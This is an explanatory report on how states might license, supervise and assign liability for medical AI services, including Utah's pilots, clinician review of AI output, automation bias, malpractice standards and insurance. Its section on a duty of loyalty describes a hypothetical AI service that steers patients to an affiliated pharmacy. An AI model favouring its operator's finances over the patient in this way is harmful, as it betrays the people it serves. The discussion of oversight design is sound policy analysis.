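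The state can revoke this permission more easily than a doctor's license, because its AI office can end an agreement without a hearing or a reason. This gives the state a lot of leverage over a company, but it might also discourage a hospital from relying on a service that could end suddenly. The state refused to suspend the program, so revocation has not yet been tested in practice.

The agreement didn't require an independent examination. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 telehealth urgent care visits that both of the company's founders co-wrote. The system's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Deseret News (2026) repeated the company's 99 percent figure at the launch. But assessing a new cough is a different task from renewing a pill that someone has taken for six years, so even an independent version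 of this study wouldn't have tested the job Utah was allowing the system to do.

The trial also went ahead without the medical board's consent. A formal license might not have required that consent either, because Utah's board only advises the licensing division. Whether doctors should have a veto depends partly on how professional self-interest might affect their decision, since the service competes with them. Even without a veto, the board could have raised its concerns about the drug list before the first patient used the service.

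### Later pilots and the end of the 12 months

The state has since given doctors a larger role. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals. The office also set up an advisory network of physicians, researchers, lawyers and others to review applications. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, the office still decides whether each pilot goes ahead.

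Applicants face more scrutiny too. Doctronic's proposal was ten pages plus attachments. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now asks for 20 to 50 pages or more, and for a working version of the product that officials can try to break. New proposals will also go to outside evaluators.

Four other companies have joined the health program. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs that aren't controlled substances. In October 2026 the state approved August AI, which also handles refills, and two companies whose systems go beyond refills. Expect Fitness offers assessments and exercises for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health can diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription for it. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. Vaidya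 (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, writes that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

Nolla's terms correct some of the weaknesses in Doctronic's. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system needs at least 95 percent agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and can't have missed any conditions that should make it stop. Doctronic's 91 percent on first review would fall short. A severe injury would automatically return Nolla to full physician review, and the company would have to report the injury within 24 hours.

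Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in late October 2026. Earlier that month, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's pilots. The agreement allowed one extension of up to a year, but the office now says it may grant two. Any continuation is up to the office, according to its FAQ, which doesn't record a decision.

Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), the law behind the sandbox was due to expire on July 1, 2027, before even a single full extension would end. If the sandbox closes, the state will need another legal basis for any AI service it wants to keep. Its slides for the medical board list several long-term possibilities, including one called "physician licensure". Under that option, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and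 the licensing division would enforce the rules from then on. The state had about 40 new pilot proposals at the time, and it asked the board to help evaluate those as well.

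## Can a clinician supervise an AI system as one supervises an assistant?

Utah started by having a physician approve every renewal that Doctronic's system recommended. Under the state's agreement, physicians would eventually check only a sample. The AMA's policy and parts of the Cicero Institute's bill also rely on a doctor to supervise the AI. Physicians already supervise residents, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but that supervision works for reasons that may not apply to AI.

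### How professionals supervise one another

In many states a nurse practitioner needs a collaborative agreement, a written contract with a physician that sets out what she may do and when she must consult the physician. Some states limit how many people one physician can supervise. A 2013 Texas law set a general limit of seven for physicians who delegate prescribing. Some states also require chart review, in which the physician reads a share of the supervised clinician's records after the visits. Tennessee's rules have required physicians to review at least 20 percent of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days.

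Supervision varies a great deal. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that physicians have no standard protocol for supervising these colleagues. Arrangements can differ even within a single clinic. At the Boston clinic that tested the chatbot AMIE, a senior physician had to oversee each resident's plan for an urgent care patient, but nurse practitioners worked without direct oversight (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*).

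Lawyers have a more general duty under the American Bar Association's model rules, which require partners and supervising lawyers to ensure that junior lawyers and nonlawyer staff meet the profession's obligations. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that a supervisor risks breaching this duty if she lets her staff use AI without making sure they check its output. They mention a senior lawyer in Massachusetts who tried to blame "interns" for citations that an AI had made up.

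A clinician supervising an assistant usually knows more than the assistant, sees enough of the work to judge it, and has time to step in. She has often done the assistant's job herself, so she can guess where a beginner will go wrong.

### Does the doctor know more than the AI?

A doctor may know less medicine than the model she supervises, but she can examine the patient and knows what the local clinic can offer. In the Boston study, reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had some help, since they could read AMIE's interview and its list of possible diagnoses before seeing the patient.

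Doctors also can't tell from medical knowledge alone how a particular program fails. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. It had learned to recognize features of the original hospital's environment instead of signs of illness. A radiologist checking one X-ray would have had little chance of noticing this, but someone comparing the algorithm's results across several hospitals could have found it fairly quickly.

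### How much of the work does she see?

The Boston researchers supervised AMIE more closely than most senior doctors supervise residents. A physician watched every conversation live and spoke to the patient afterward. The physicians stepped in three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

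In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, the clinicians who then treated the patients reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. They returned only about three-fifths of the surveys, so the true proportion could be higher or lower. A trial that counted every visit as reviewed would have overstated how much supervision took place.

Vedadi and colleagues tried to make review easier by separating the interview from the advice. Their version of AMIE questions the patient but may not diagnose or recommend treatment. It then writes a note and a draft message for a physician, who can edit them, approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The physician can also check the note against the full transcript, but omissions are harder to spot than false statements. One note reproduced in the paper didn't mention that the patient might need hospital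 care.

Other systems act on their own and call a doctor only for difficult cases, an arrangement developers often call having a "human on the loop". Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare the doctor to a school principal who doesn't know about a problem until a student appears at the office. The arrangement depends on the AI detecting when it needs help, and they think AI is much worse at this than at diagnosis. A resident can also be overconfident, but her supervisor can check her work without being asked.

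### Reviewing 2,000 cases a day

Suppose an AI service handles 2,000 cases a day and a physician takes three minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day. The service would need 12.5 physicians if each spent eight hours a day on review, or about 17 at a more realistic six hours.

Full review takes a lot of physician time but could still be worthwhile. Seeing the same patients in person for 15 minutes each would take 500 hours, five times as long, so full review would let each physician cover five times as many people. Vedadi and colleagues also found that doctors spent less time overseeing their system than doctors in earlier research had spent conducting consultations themselves.

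One physician could review a 5 percent sample, which would contain 100 cases a day and take five hours. But if the system made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 cases, it would make about 60 in a month, and the sample would include only about three of them. Tennessee's 20 percent sample would include about 12 of them and take 20 hours a day to review. If the physician reviewed cases after treatment, as with most chart review, even the errors she found might come to light too late to help the patients.

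Sampling is much better at detecting a sudden decline. If an update raised the serious error rate to 1 in 100, a 5 percent sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one serious error within three days. The service would have made about 60 serious errors by then, but the company could stop it before it made thousands.

The sample needs to be random. Restrepo and colleagues warn that a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs of an AI draft accurate may relax just before reaching an invented case. They illustrate this with a mathematical model whose output is correct for a while, then suddenly becomes fabricated. The model is too simple to predict when a real AI system will fail, but their advice to check every citation is still sensible.

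The example also shows why a Texas-style limit wouldn't work for AI. Limiting a physician to seven assistants limits her workload because each assistant can see only so many patients. One AI system can handle 2,000 patients a day, so a state would have to limit the number of cases per reviewer instead.

### Do doctors catch the errors they see?

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes every error she sees. In a randomized crossover experiment in China, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 MRI scans for a torn knee ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI program's diagnosis and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. But 132 of the 290 errors they made with its help, or 45.5 percent, were on scans that the AI got wrong and the same clinician had read correctly without it.

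The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. They had warned the clinicians not to rely completely on the program, given them examples of its mistakes, and shown them its confidence in each diagnosis. In interviews afterward, the clinicians denied that the program had misled them.

The 45.5 percent is a share of a small number of errors. The AI corrected clinicians' mistakes 833 times, about six times as often as it misled them. The results imply that the AI alone was right about 90.9 percent of the time, so clinicians using it did better than either the AI or clinicians alone. The experiment tested only one injury, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

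The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a harsher test by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. A system wrong this often probably shouldn't get a license, so the experiment is better evidence of how far trust can mislead a reviewer than of how often that would happen with a licensed system.

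Explaining an AI's answer may not help clinicians much in catching its errors. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine when the models also gave explanations. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the FDA's exemption for decision support that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation won't rely on it too heavily.

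### Doctors, AI and both together

Supervision can miss some errors and still be better than none. To find out whether it is, researchers have to compare the AI alone with the AI and a doctor together. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists three randomized studies that report results for doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
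|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on six case histories (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management decisions on five case histories (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Including the right diagnosis in a list of ten, 302 published cases (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors did better with AI than without it in all three studies, but never better than the AI alone. In the management study, the difference between doctors with AI and AI alone was too small to mean much. All three used written cases instead of real patients. The models, GPT-4 and a version of Google's PaLM 2, are also several generations old.

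In the two GPT-4 studies, doctors could consult the model as they worked. They weren't checking an answer it had already reached, so the results don't directly measure supervision. Some newer studies test doctors and AI only separately. In a 2026 test on 76 emergency room cases, for example, OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1 percent and doctors in 55.3 percent.

Vedadi and colleagues tested something closer to real supervision. They used actors to play patients in 60 scenarios and randomly assigned the interviews to AMIE, to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, or to early-career doctors. Experienced physicians then reviewed the cases, and the final decisions were better when AMIE had done the interview. But the human interviewers had to follow restrictions designed for the AI, and the researchers acknowledge that their study probably underestimates clinicians.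 The study supports using AI as a supervised assistant, but it is weaker evidence that the supervisor improves on what the AI would do alone.

### Could a reviewer make the results worse?

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two coauthors argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that a clinician could supervise an AI system as she would an assistant. But they think that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, having a doctor correct its errors is likely to make care worse.

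Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes evidence on how well humans and AI perform together. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that human-AI teams did better than humans alone when the humans were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a human lowered its performance. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI didn't outperform the AI alone.

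Emanuel and his coauthors give two reasons. People tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts do this most. Doctors may also lose skills as they rely more on AI, as seems to have happened to some who used it during colonoscopies. Overriding good advice is almost the opposite of automation bias, in which people accept bad advice, but the same reviewer can make both mistakes in different cases.

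Suppose an AI is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a proportion *c* of those errors but wrongly changes a proportion *w* of the AI's correct answers. Review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means *ce* > *w*(1 − *e*).

In the knee experiment, the AI was wrong in about 9.1 percent of readings. The clinicians using it got about 67 percent of those right, and they got wrong about 0.7 percent of the readings that the AI had right. They therefore corrected the AI's errors in about 6.1 percent of all readings and introduced errors in about 0.6 percent. If the 67 percent and 0.7 percent rates stayed the same, the clinicians would introduce more errors than they corrected once the AI's error rate fell below about 1 percent. Both rates would probably change, though, because people tend to override a system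 less when they trust it more.

Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an even more accurate system, one that is right 99.9 percent of the time. A reviewer who corrected half of its errors would improve overall accuracy only if they wrongly changed fewer than about 1 in 2,000 of its correct answers.

This calculation counts all errors equally. A doctor who prevents one fatal overdose and orders three unnecessary blood tests adds more errors than she removes, but she has still helped. A state could therefore limit a reviewer to blocking dangerous decisions and let the AI's answer stand in minor disagreements.

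### How strong is the argument?

The reasoning is sound if AI alone is better, but most of the evidence for that comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and his coauthors acknowledge. In one study they cite, doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Some evidence comes from real patients. In a 2023 randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosing patients who could have any condition.

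Coauthors Vinod Khosla and his son Neal also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal runs. This is a good reason to check the paper's choice of studies, but it doesn't account for the findings of the 2024 meta-analysis, which was mostly not about medicine.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomized trial in Kenya in which AI support improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. The trial didn't test AI alone, so its result is also a reason not to assume that doctors give better care with AI than without it.

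In a broader reply, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test isn't in itself the practice of medicine. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that Whyte also argued that care requires human judgment and intuition, and cites a survey in which 99 percent of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

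Whyte is right that someone with chest pain needs more than a diagnosis. But the JAMA essay is about cognitive tasks, and a patient could reasonably want a nurse at the bedside and an unedited AI reading of the heart trace. The survey shows that doctors want final authority, but it doesn't help decide whether that authority improves care. Prasad, a physician who noted how angry other doctors were about the essay, thinks its central claim is "absolutely possible".

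### Deciding what the human is for

Much of this dispute assumes that the doctor is there to correct mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles a person might have: keeping a service running when the technology fails, explaining a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, slowing the process down or taking responsibility. The paper argues that regulators should design rules for the whole system of human and machine instead of simply adding a human to the machine.

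*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) applies this to medicine. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price said that asking a doctor to deliver a result kindly is different from asking her to check its accuracy. Delivering it kindly requires time with the patient, while checking it requires time with the evidence and perhaps a chance to form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

Price also points out that a clinic without an ophthalmologist gains nothing from an AI tool if an ophthalmologist must check every result. In the short term, Price would give clinicians limited, clearly defined roles, with training and support. In the longer term, developers would test some systems for use with little clinical oversight, and experts would audit random samples of the systems' work.

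A license could specify the supervisor's role in the same way, so that no one has to claim to check all 2,000 of the blood pressure service's cases. A nurse might call patients who seem confused, a physician might approve only the riskiest dose changes, and an outside team might audit a random sample.

### A supervisor in name only

If a company instead hired one physician to approve all 2,000 cases in an eight-hour day, she would have about 14 seconds for each. She could do little more than sign off on them, and when a patient was hurt, the company could point to her signature. AIhub explains that the researcher Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person in it absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

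Even a doctor with enough time to supervise an AI tool can be in a difficult position. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) imagines a specialist who sees what she considers a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify her decision, and she may be liable for the delay if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on clinicians in this way shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

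*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against scapegoating people for failures that are often outside their control. But supervisors should still bear some responsibility, since a doctor who had time to read a case and approved it unread has failed at her job. Her responsibility should depend on whether she could have reviewed the case properly. According to *Beyond Automation*, a clinician can't meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

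A state could make such conditions part of a deployer's license, including a maximum number of cases per reviewer. It could also require the deployer to record how long each review took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the AI. Those records would help a board distinguish a doctor who neglected the reviews from one who never had time to do them.

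## What duty of care would apply, and who would pay for a breach?

A log of rushed reviews may help a board decide whether a supervising doctor was at fault, but it doesn't compensate the injured patient. The patient can seek money for hospital bills through a malpractice suit, but courts developed malpractice law for human defendants.

### A malpractice claim without a doctor

Suppose a 38-year-old man tells a licensed AI service that he feels tired and has had rectal bleeding for a month. No clinician takes part. The service replies that he probably has hemorrhoids and should eat more fiber. Fourteen months later, a surgeon finds colon cancer that has spread. To win a malpractice suit against the company, he must prove the usual elements of duty, breach of the standard of care, causation and losses.

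A doctor owes a duty of care to anyone she accepts as a patient. It is less clear that a chatbot's operator owes one to its users, especially if the terms of use say that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice. Under the Cicero Institute's model bill, a licensed service enters a provider–patient relationship, with the usual professional duty and civil liability, when it treats a specific patient who reasonably relies on it for a health care decision. The company could still argue that it wasn't reasonable to rely on a chatbot for a month of bleeding, though its license to assess him would make that argument awkward.

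The company couldn't easily blame the software either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case was about a discounted fare and doesn't bind American courts, though they would probably reject the argument too.

To prove causation, the patient needs experts to testify that an earlier diagnosis would probably have improved his outcome, as he would in a suit against a doctor. The company might argue that nobody could have predicted the model's answer. Blycha and colleagues reply that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A missed cancer is an obvious risk for a service that assesses bleeding. The last element, damages, barely changes, because lost wages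 and chemotherapy cost the same whoever made the mistake.

Breach is the hard part, since the court has to compare the service with something.

### Three ways to judge the missed cancer

The Cicero Institute's bill compares the service with a reasonable and prudent human provider in the same or a similar specialty and setting. Courts already know how to make this kind of comparison. Doctors would testify about what they would have asked the man and whether they would have ordered a blood count or a colonoscopy. The word "setting" could matter a lot, though. A company would prefer to be compared with a doctor who answers messages and can't examine the man, rather than with a doctor in a clinic.

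A court could instead ask how a reasonably good AI system of the same kind would have answered. This standard would be practical to test, because an expert could put the man's exact words to five rival systems a hundred times each, which nobody can do with doctors. But the models available when he asked may be out of service by the time of the trial, and it would be unfair to judge the company by newer ones. Systems from companies that rent the same underlying model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so each company could cite the others' mistakes as proof that its own was normal.

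The third standard is strict liability for defects, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect, though, and the patient would probably have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the mistake. If a court followed *Garcia*, he would also do better to base his claim on a missing feature than on the sentence about hemorrhoids. The missing features in that case included age verification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). Here the missing feature might be a rule that sends everyone with persistent bleeding to a doctor.

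The choice of standard matters most when doctors and AI systems are good at different things.

| Who would usually have suspected cancer? | Reasonable human | Reasonable AI system | Strict liability for defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most doctors and most AI systems | Breach | Breach | Probably a defect, since rivals had a better design |
| Most doctors but few AI systems | Breach | No breach | Uncertain, since a better design may not have been feasible |
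| Most AI systems but few doctors | No breach | Breach | Probably a defect, since rivals had a better design |

Holding AI to the standard of a human doctor protects patients best while AI is worse than doctors at a task. Once AI is better, that standard lets a company sell a system that makes mistakes its rivals' systems no longer make.

A legislature could also go beyond liability for defects and make the company pay for any injury that its system's error causes. This needn't cost more than malpractice does now if the system makes few enough errors. If doctors miss 100 cancers among 1,000 patients with early cancer, and courts would find negligence in 20 of those cases, the doctors owe compensation to 20 patients. An AI service that missed only 20 cancers and compensated every patient it missed would pay the same number of people. But if it missed 100, it would owe five times as much as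 the doctors.

Blycha and colleagues say that whether to hold whoever deploys an AI agent strictly liable is an open legal question. They warn that strict liability could deter companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage the risk, including through insurance.

### How a better tool changes the standard for doctors

Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the human standard of care could evolve to include AI, which would change what counts as reasonable practice.

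In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The court reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed the decision. But if a cheap program caught 95 of 100 subtle cancers and unaided doctors caught 60, a patient's lawyer could make a similar argument against a doctor who hadn't used the program. The American Law Institute's newer test, which lets a jury find customary practice inadequate, makes that argument easier to make.

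Professional guidance could have the same effect more gradually. The law firm Baker Donelson's *AI governance in health care* describes September 2025 guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, as a new standard of care for institutions. No court has to adopt that description, but an expert witness could cite the guidance. For individual clinicians, KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that the standard of a reasonably prudent psychiatrist increasingly includes how she oversees AI.

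A doctor can use an AI tool without following its recommendations. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) gives the example of a sepsis program that recommends fluids and an antibiotic without knowing that the patient has kidney failure, which could make the treatment fatal. Ignoring the sepsis alert could be negligent, but giving the recommended treatment could be just as negligent.

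If reasonable doctors come to rely on AI, a court that compares an AI service with a reasonable doctor will be comparing it with a doctor who uses AI. The result in the last row of the table would then change from "no breach" to "breach", and the human standard would have moved close to the AI standard without any change in the statute.

### Who pays under each proposal?

Bressman and colleagues would divide liability by autonomy and risk. According to the table published by Penn LDI, the supervising clinician and her institution would be liable if the system had a restricted license or performed a higher-risk function. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy. This is reasonable because a clinician who checks each answer has a chance to stop a bad one, although automation bias makes that chance smaller than it looks. But the table's example of autonomy is lower-risk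 work, so the table leaves unclear who would pay when a system working alone on something dangerous, such as triaging chest pain at night, makes a mistake.

"Developer" is also ambiguous when one company builds a model and another turns it into a medical service. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court in *Garcia* allowed product liability claims against Google as a component maker, because the chatbot allegedly ran on Google's language model. A patient might therefore be able to sue the model's supplier as well as the company whose name was on the app.

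Under the Cicero Institute's bill, the licensed company is the main defendant. It must carry professional liability insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients it sees. The bill's example is $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total. The company also needs a bond of at least $50,000 for claims and failures that its insurance doesn't cover. If it closes, its insurance must continue for the state's time limit on malpractice claims plus one year. This would help the man in the example, who learned of the mistake 14 months later.

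The bill's example coverage amounts would be far too small for a large service. Suppose a service has a million encounters a year and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000. If only 1 in 50 of those errors led to a payment, averaging $400,000, the company would owe $8 million a year. The state could demand more coverage because of the service's scale, but a busy agency might copy the bill's figures.

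The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move liability away from doctors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which let a vendor make its customers cover its losses. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended and still harm a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the product's harmful errors.

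Protecting a doctor whose hospital gave her no choice, or who couldn't have known that the program was reading an outdated diagnosis, seems fair, but it could leave the patient with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a state adopted the AMA's shield and its courts accepted that defense, the doctor could blame the software and the developer could point to its contract. A shield for doctors would need to come with a rule that developers can't contract out of liability to patients.

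Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. The law may be moving that way, but his description overstates what courts have decided in health cases. In August, the Congressional Research Service found that the suits it reviewed were generally in their early phases and had produced no findings on the merits.

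### Does a limit on damages defeat the purpose?

During a company's trial period, the Cicero Institute's bill caps non-economic damages, which compensate for pain, disfigurement and other losses without a price. The bill leaves the amount for each state to set. The cap applies only if the company substantially complies with the act and its consent rules, and it doesn't apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or willful misconduct. It also doesn't affect court orders, state discipline, or damages for medical bills and lost wages.

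Suppose a state capped damages for suffering at $250,000. If a jury awarded the man with colon cancer $1.2 million for treatment and lost earnings and $1 million for suffering, he would receive $1.45 million, about two-thirds of the total. A retired woman with the same illness might have $60,000 in costs and the same $1 million for suffering. She would receive $310,000, or 29 percent. Such a cap takes the largest share from people who earn little, including children and the elderly.

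The bill's sponsors reply in the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026), written for an earlier version of the bill, that the limit encourages companies to enter the market while keeping clear standards for negligence. They also argue that a licensed service gives patients recourse that unregulated consumer apps don't. The second claim is exaggerated, since people have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over their consumer apps. Still, a patient with an established provider–patient relationship and an insured defendant has a much better chance of collecting, and a limited insurance payment is worth more than a larger judgment that a bankrupt startup can't pay.

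That defense of the limit works only if insurers would refuse to cover these companies without it, and the sponsors offer no evidence that they would. The limit would also apply during the trial, when the state knows least about a system's error rate and most needs the company to be careful. It would be easier to justify in the many states that already limit non-economic damages in suits against doctors. In other states, an AI company in the trial would get protection that an experienced physician doesn't have.

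The consent rules also have a gap. A fully autonomous service with a provisional license must tell patients that their damages may be limited. The limit also covers supervised services, but their required notice doesn't mention it. The bill sets no maximum length for the trial period and relies on the company to apply for a full license, so a company content with the state's restrictions might have a reason not to hurry.

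### A duty of loyalty

A competent adviser can still serve someone else's interests. An AI service might correctly diagnose high blood pressure and choose a suitable drug, but send the prescription to its parent company's pharmacy, which charges $40 more. The patient has received competent care, so a standard based on competence wouldn't help him.

The Cicero Institute's bill adds a duty of loyalty. A supervised or fully autonomous service must act solely in the patient's best clinical interest and protect his finances as well as his health. A company breaches this duty if it configures the service to favor its own or an affiliate's financial interests when a similar, clinically appropriate option would give the patient better value. The duty does not apply to advisory services, even those that need a license because they guide urgent decisions. The word "configured" could also be a problem,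 since a model might learn a preference for a brand from its training data without anyone configuring it to do so.

The bill bans advertisements, sponsored results and other paid commercial content during a clinical encounter or in a diagnosis or treatment plan. The rule is clear, and an inspector could check compliance by reading transcripts. It doesn't expressly cover an advertisement emailed the next morning, or one shown on another site based on what the patient said. Utah's chatbot law deals more directly with using conversations to choose advertisements.

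The rule on steering patients to affiliates is weaker. A company may not use a model's weights or prompts to favor an affiliated pharmacy, specialist or manufacturer unless the patient gets an objectively verifiable advantage. But under the bill, "enhanced convenience through vertical integration" counts as an advantage. An affiliated pharmacy will nearly always be more convenient, because the company can connect it to the service and leave competing pharmacies out.

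A separate clause lets the company satisfy its duty of loyalty by clearly disclosing the affiliation when it makes the recommendation. The company could then recommend the $40 pharmacy as long as a line under the pharmacy's name identified its owner. Investment advisers can similarly handle many conflicts of interest through disclosure and the client's consent. Federal law is stricter with doctors. It generally bars a physician from referring Medicare patients for certain services, such as laboratory tests, to a business in which she has a financial interest, even if she tells the patient about it.

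The state can also audit a service's referrals and prescriptions. If the service recommends an affiliate significantly more often than the regional average or another suitable benchmark, the law presumes unlawful steering and the company has to prove otherwise. This is the strongest part of the scheme, because 10,000 referrals might reveal steering that a single referral rarely could. For example, if other prescribers send 10 percent of their patients to the affiliated pharmacy and the AI service sends 60 percent, the company would have to explain the difference.

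It could do so fairly easily by showing that the affiliate was cheaper, better coordinated or more convenient. The bill relies on the company's saved copies of its system for proof, but these needn't include a general-purpose model rented from someone else. If the preference came from inside that model, the copies might show no sign of it. A dominant service would also distort the benchmark. If it wrote half of the region's prescriptions, the regional average in the example would be 35 percent instead of 10. A regulator could avoid this by leaving the service's own referrals out of the average. The bill also leaves unclear whether disclosure, which satisfies the duty of loyalty, excuses steering.

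### What insurers will cover

All of these proposals depend on someone being able to pay, and insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Older policies often didn't mention AI, so a company could be covered by default. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes a shift toward policies that explicitly cover or exclude AI, and dates the standard exclusion for generative AI to January 2026.

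*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions. The first removes generative AI from a business's general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. The second removes it only from coverage for personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from coverage for a company's products. Either the first or the third could leave a chatbot company without bodily injury coverage if its chatbot missed a cancer.

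Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions. In July, Carrier Management (2026) reported that nobody would know how widely insurers were using them until policies came up for renewal. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found them spreading through both general liability and professional policies. An exclusion doesn't always settle whether a claim is covered, because courts read exclusions narrowly. United Policyholders' *Policyholders should negotiate to limit AI exclusions at renewal* suggests that a court might refuse to apply a very broad exclusion if AI had only a remote connection to the claim.

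Malpractice insurers have so far been more accommodating, at least while a doctor remains in charge. The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no AI exclusion and would defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. Medical Protection's *New policy* (2025), from a British organization that defends doctors, helps members who use AI, but only if a clinician oversees it and makes the final decision. It excludes fully autonomous systems and product liability claims.

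Some specialist insurers now sell that kind of cover. Lloyd's *Armilla AI* describes a Canadian firm that sells only AI liability insurance, covering risks such as algorithmic errors, invented output and models that get worse over time. Doctronic says the malpractice policy for its AI holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor, according to Fortune (2026). An insurance policy can't really do that, because it pays for a company's liability, within its terms, while a court decides whether the company is liable. Mello told Marketplace that hardly anyone has asked a court to decide this.

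Doctronic's cofounder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that if patients had problems, whether or not the AI caused them, "we will take the risk". His statement fits poorly with the terms of service that Utah officials wanted changed. A statute voiding such terms would protect patients better than a promise made in an interview.

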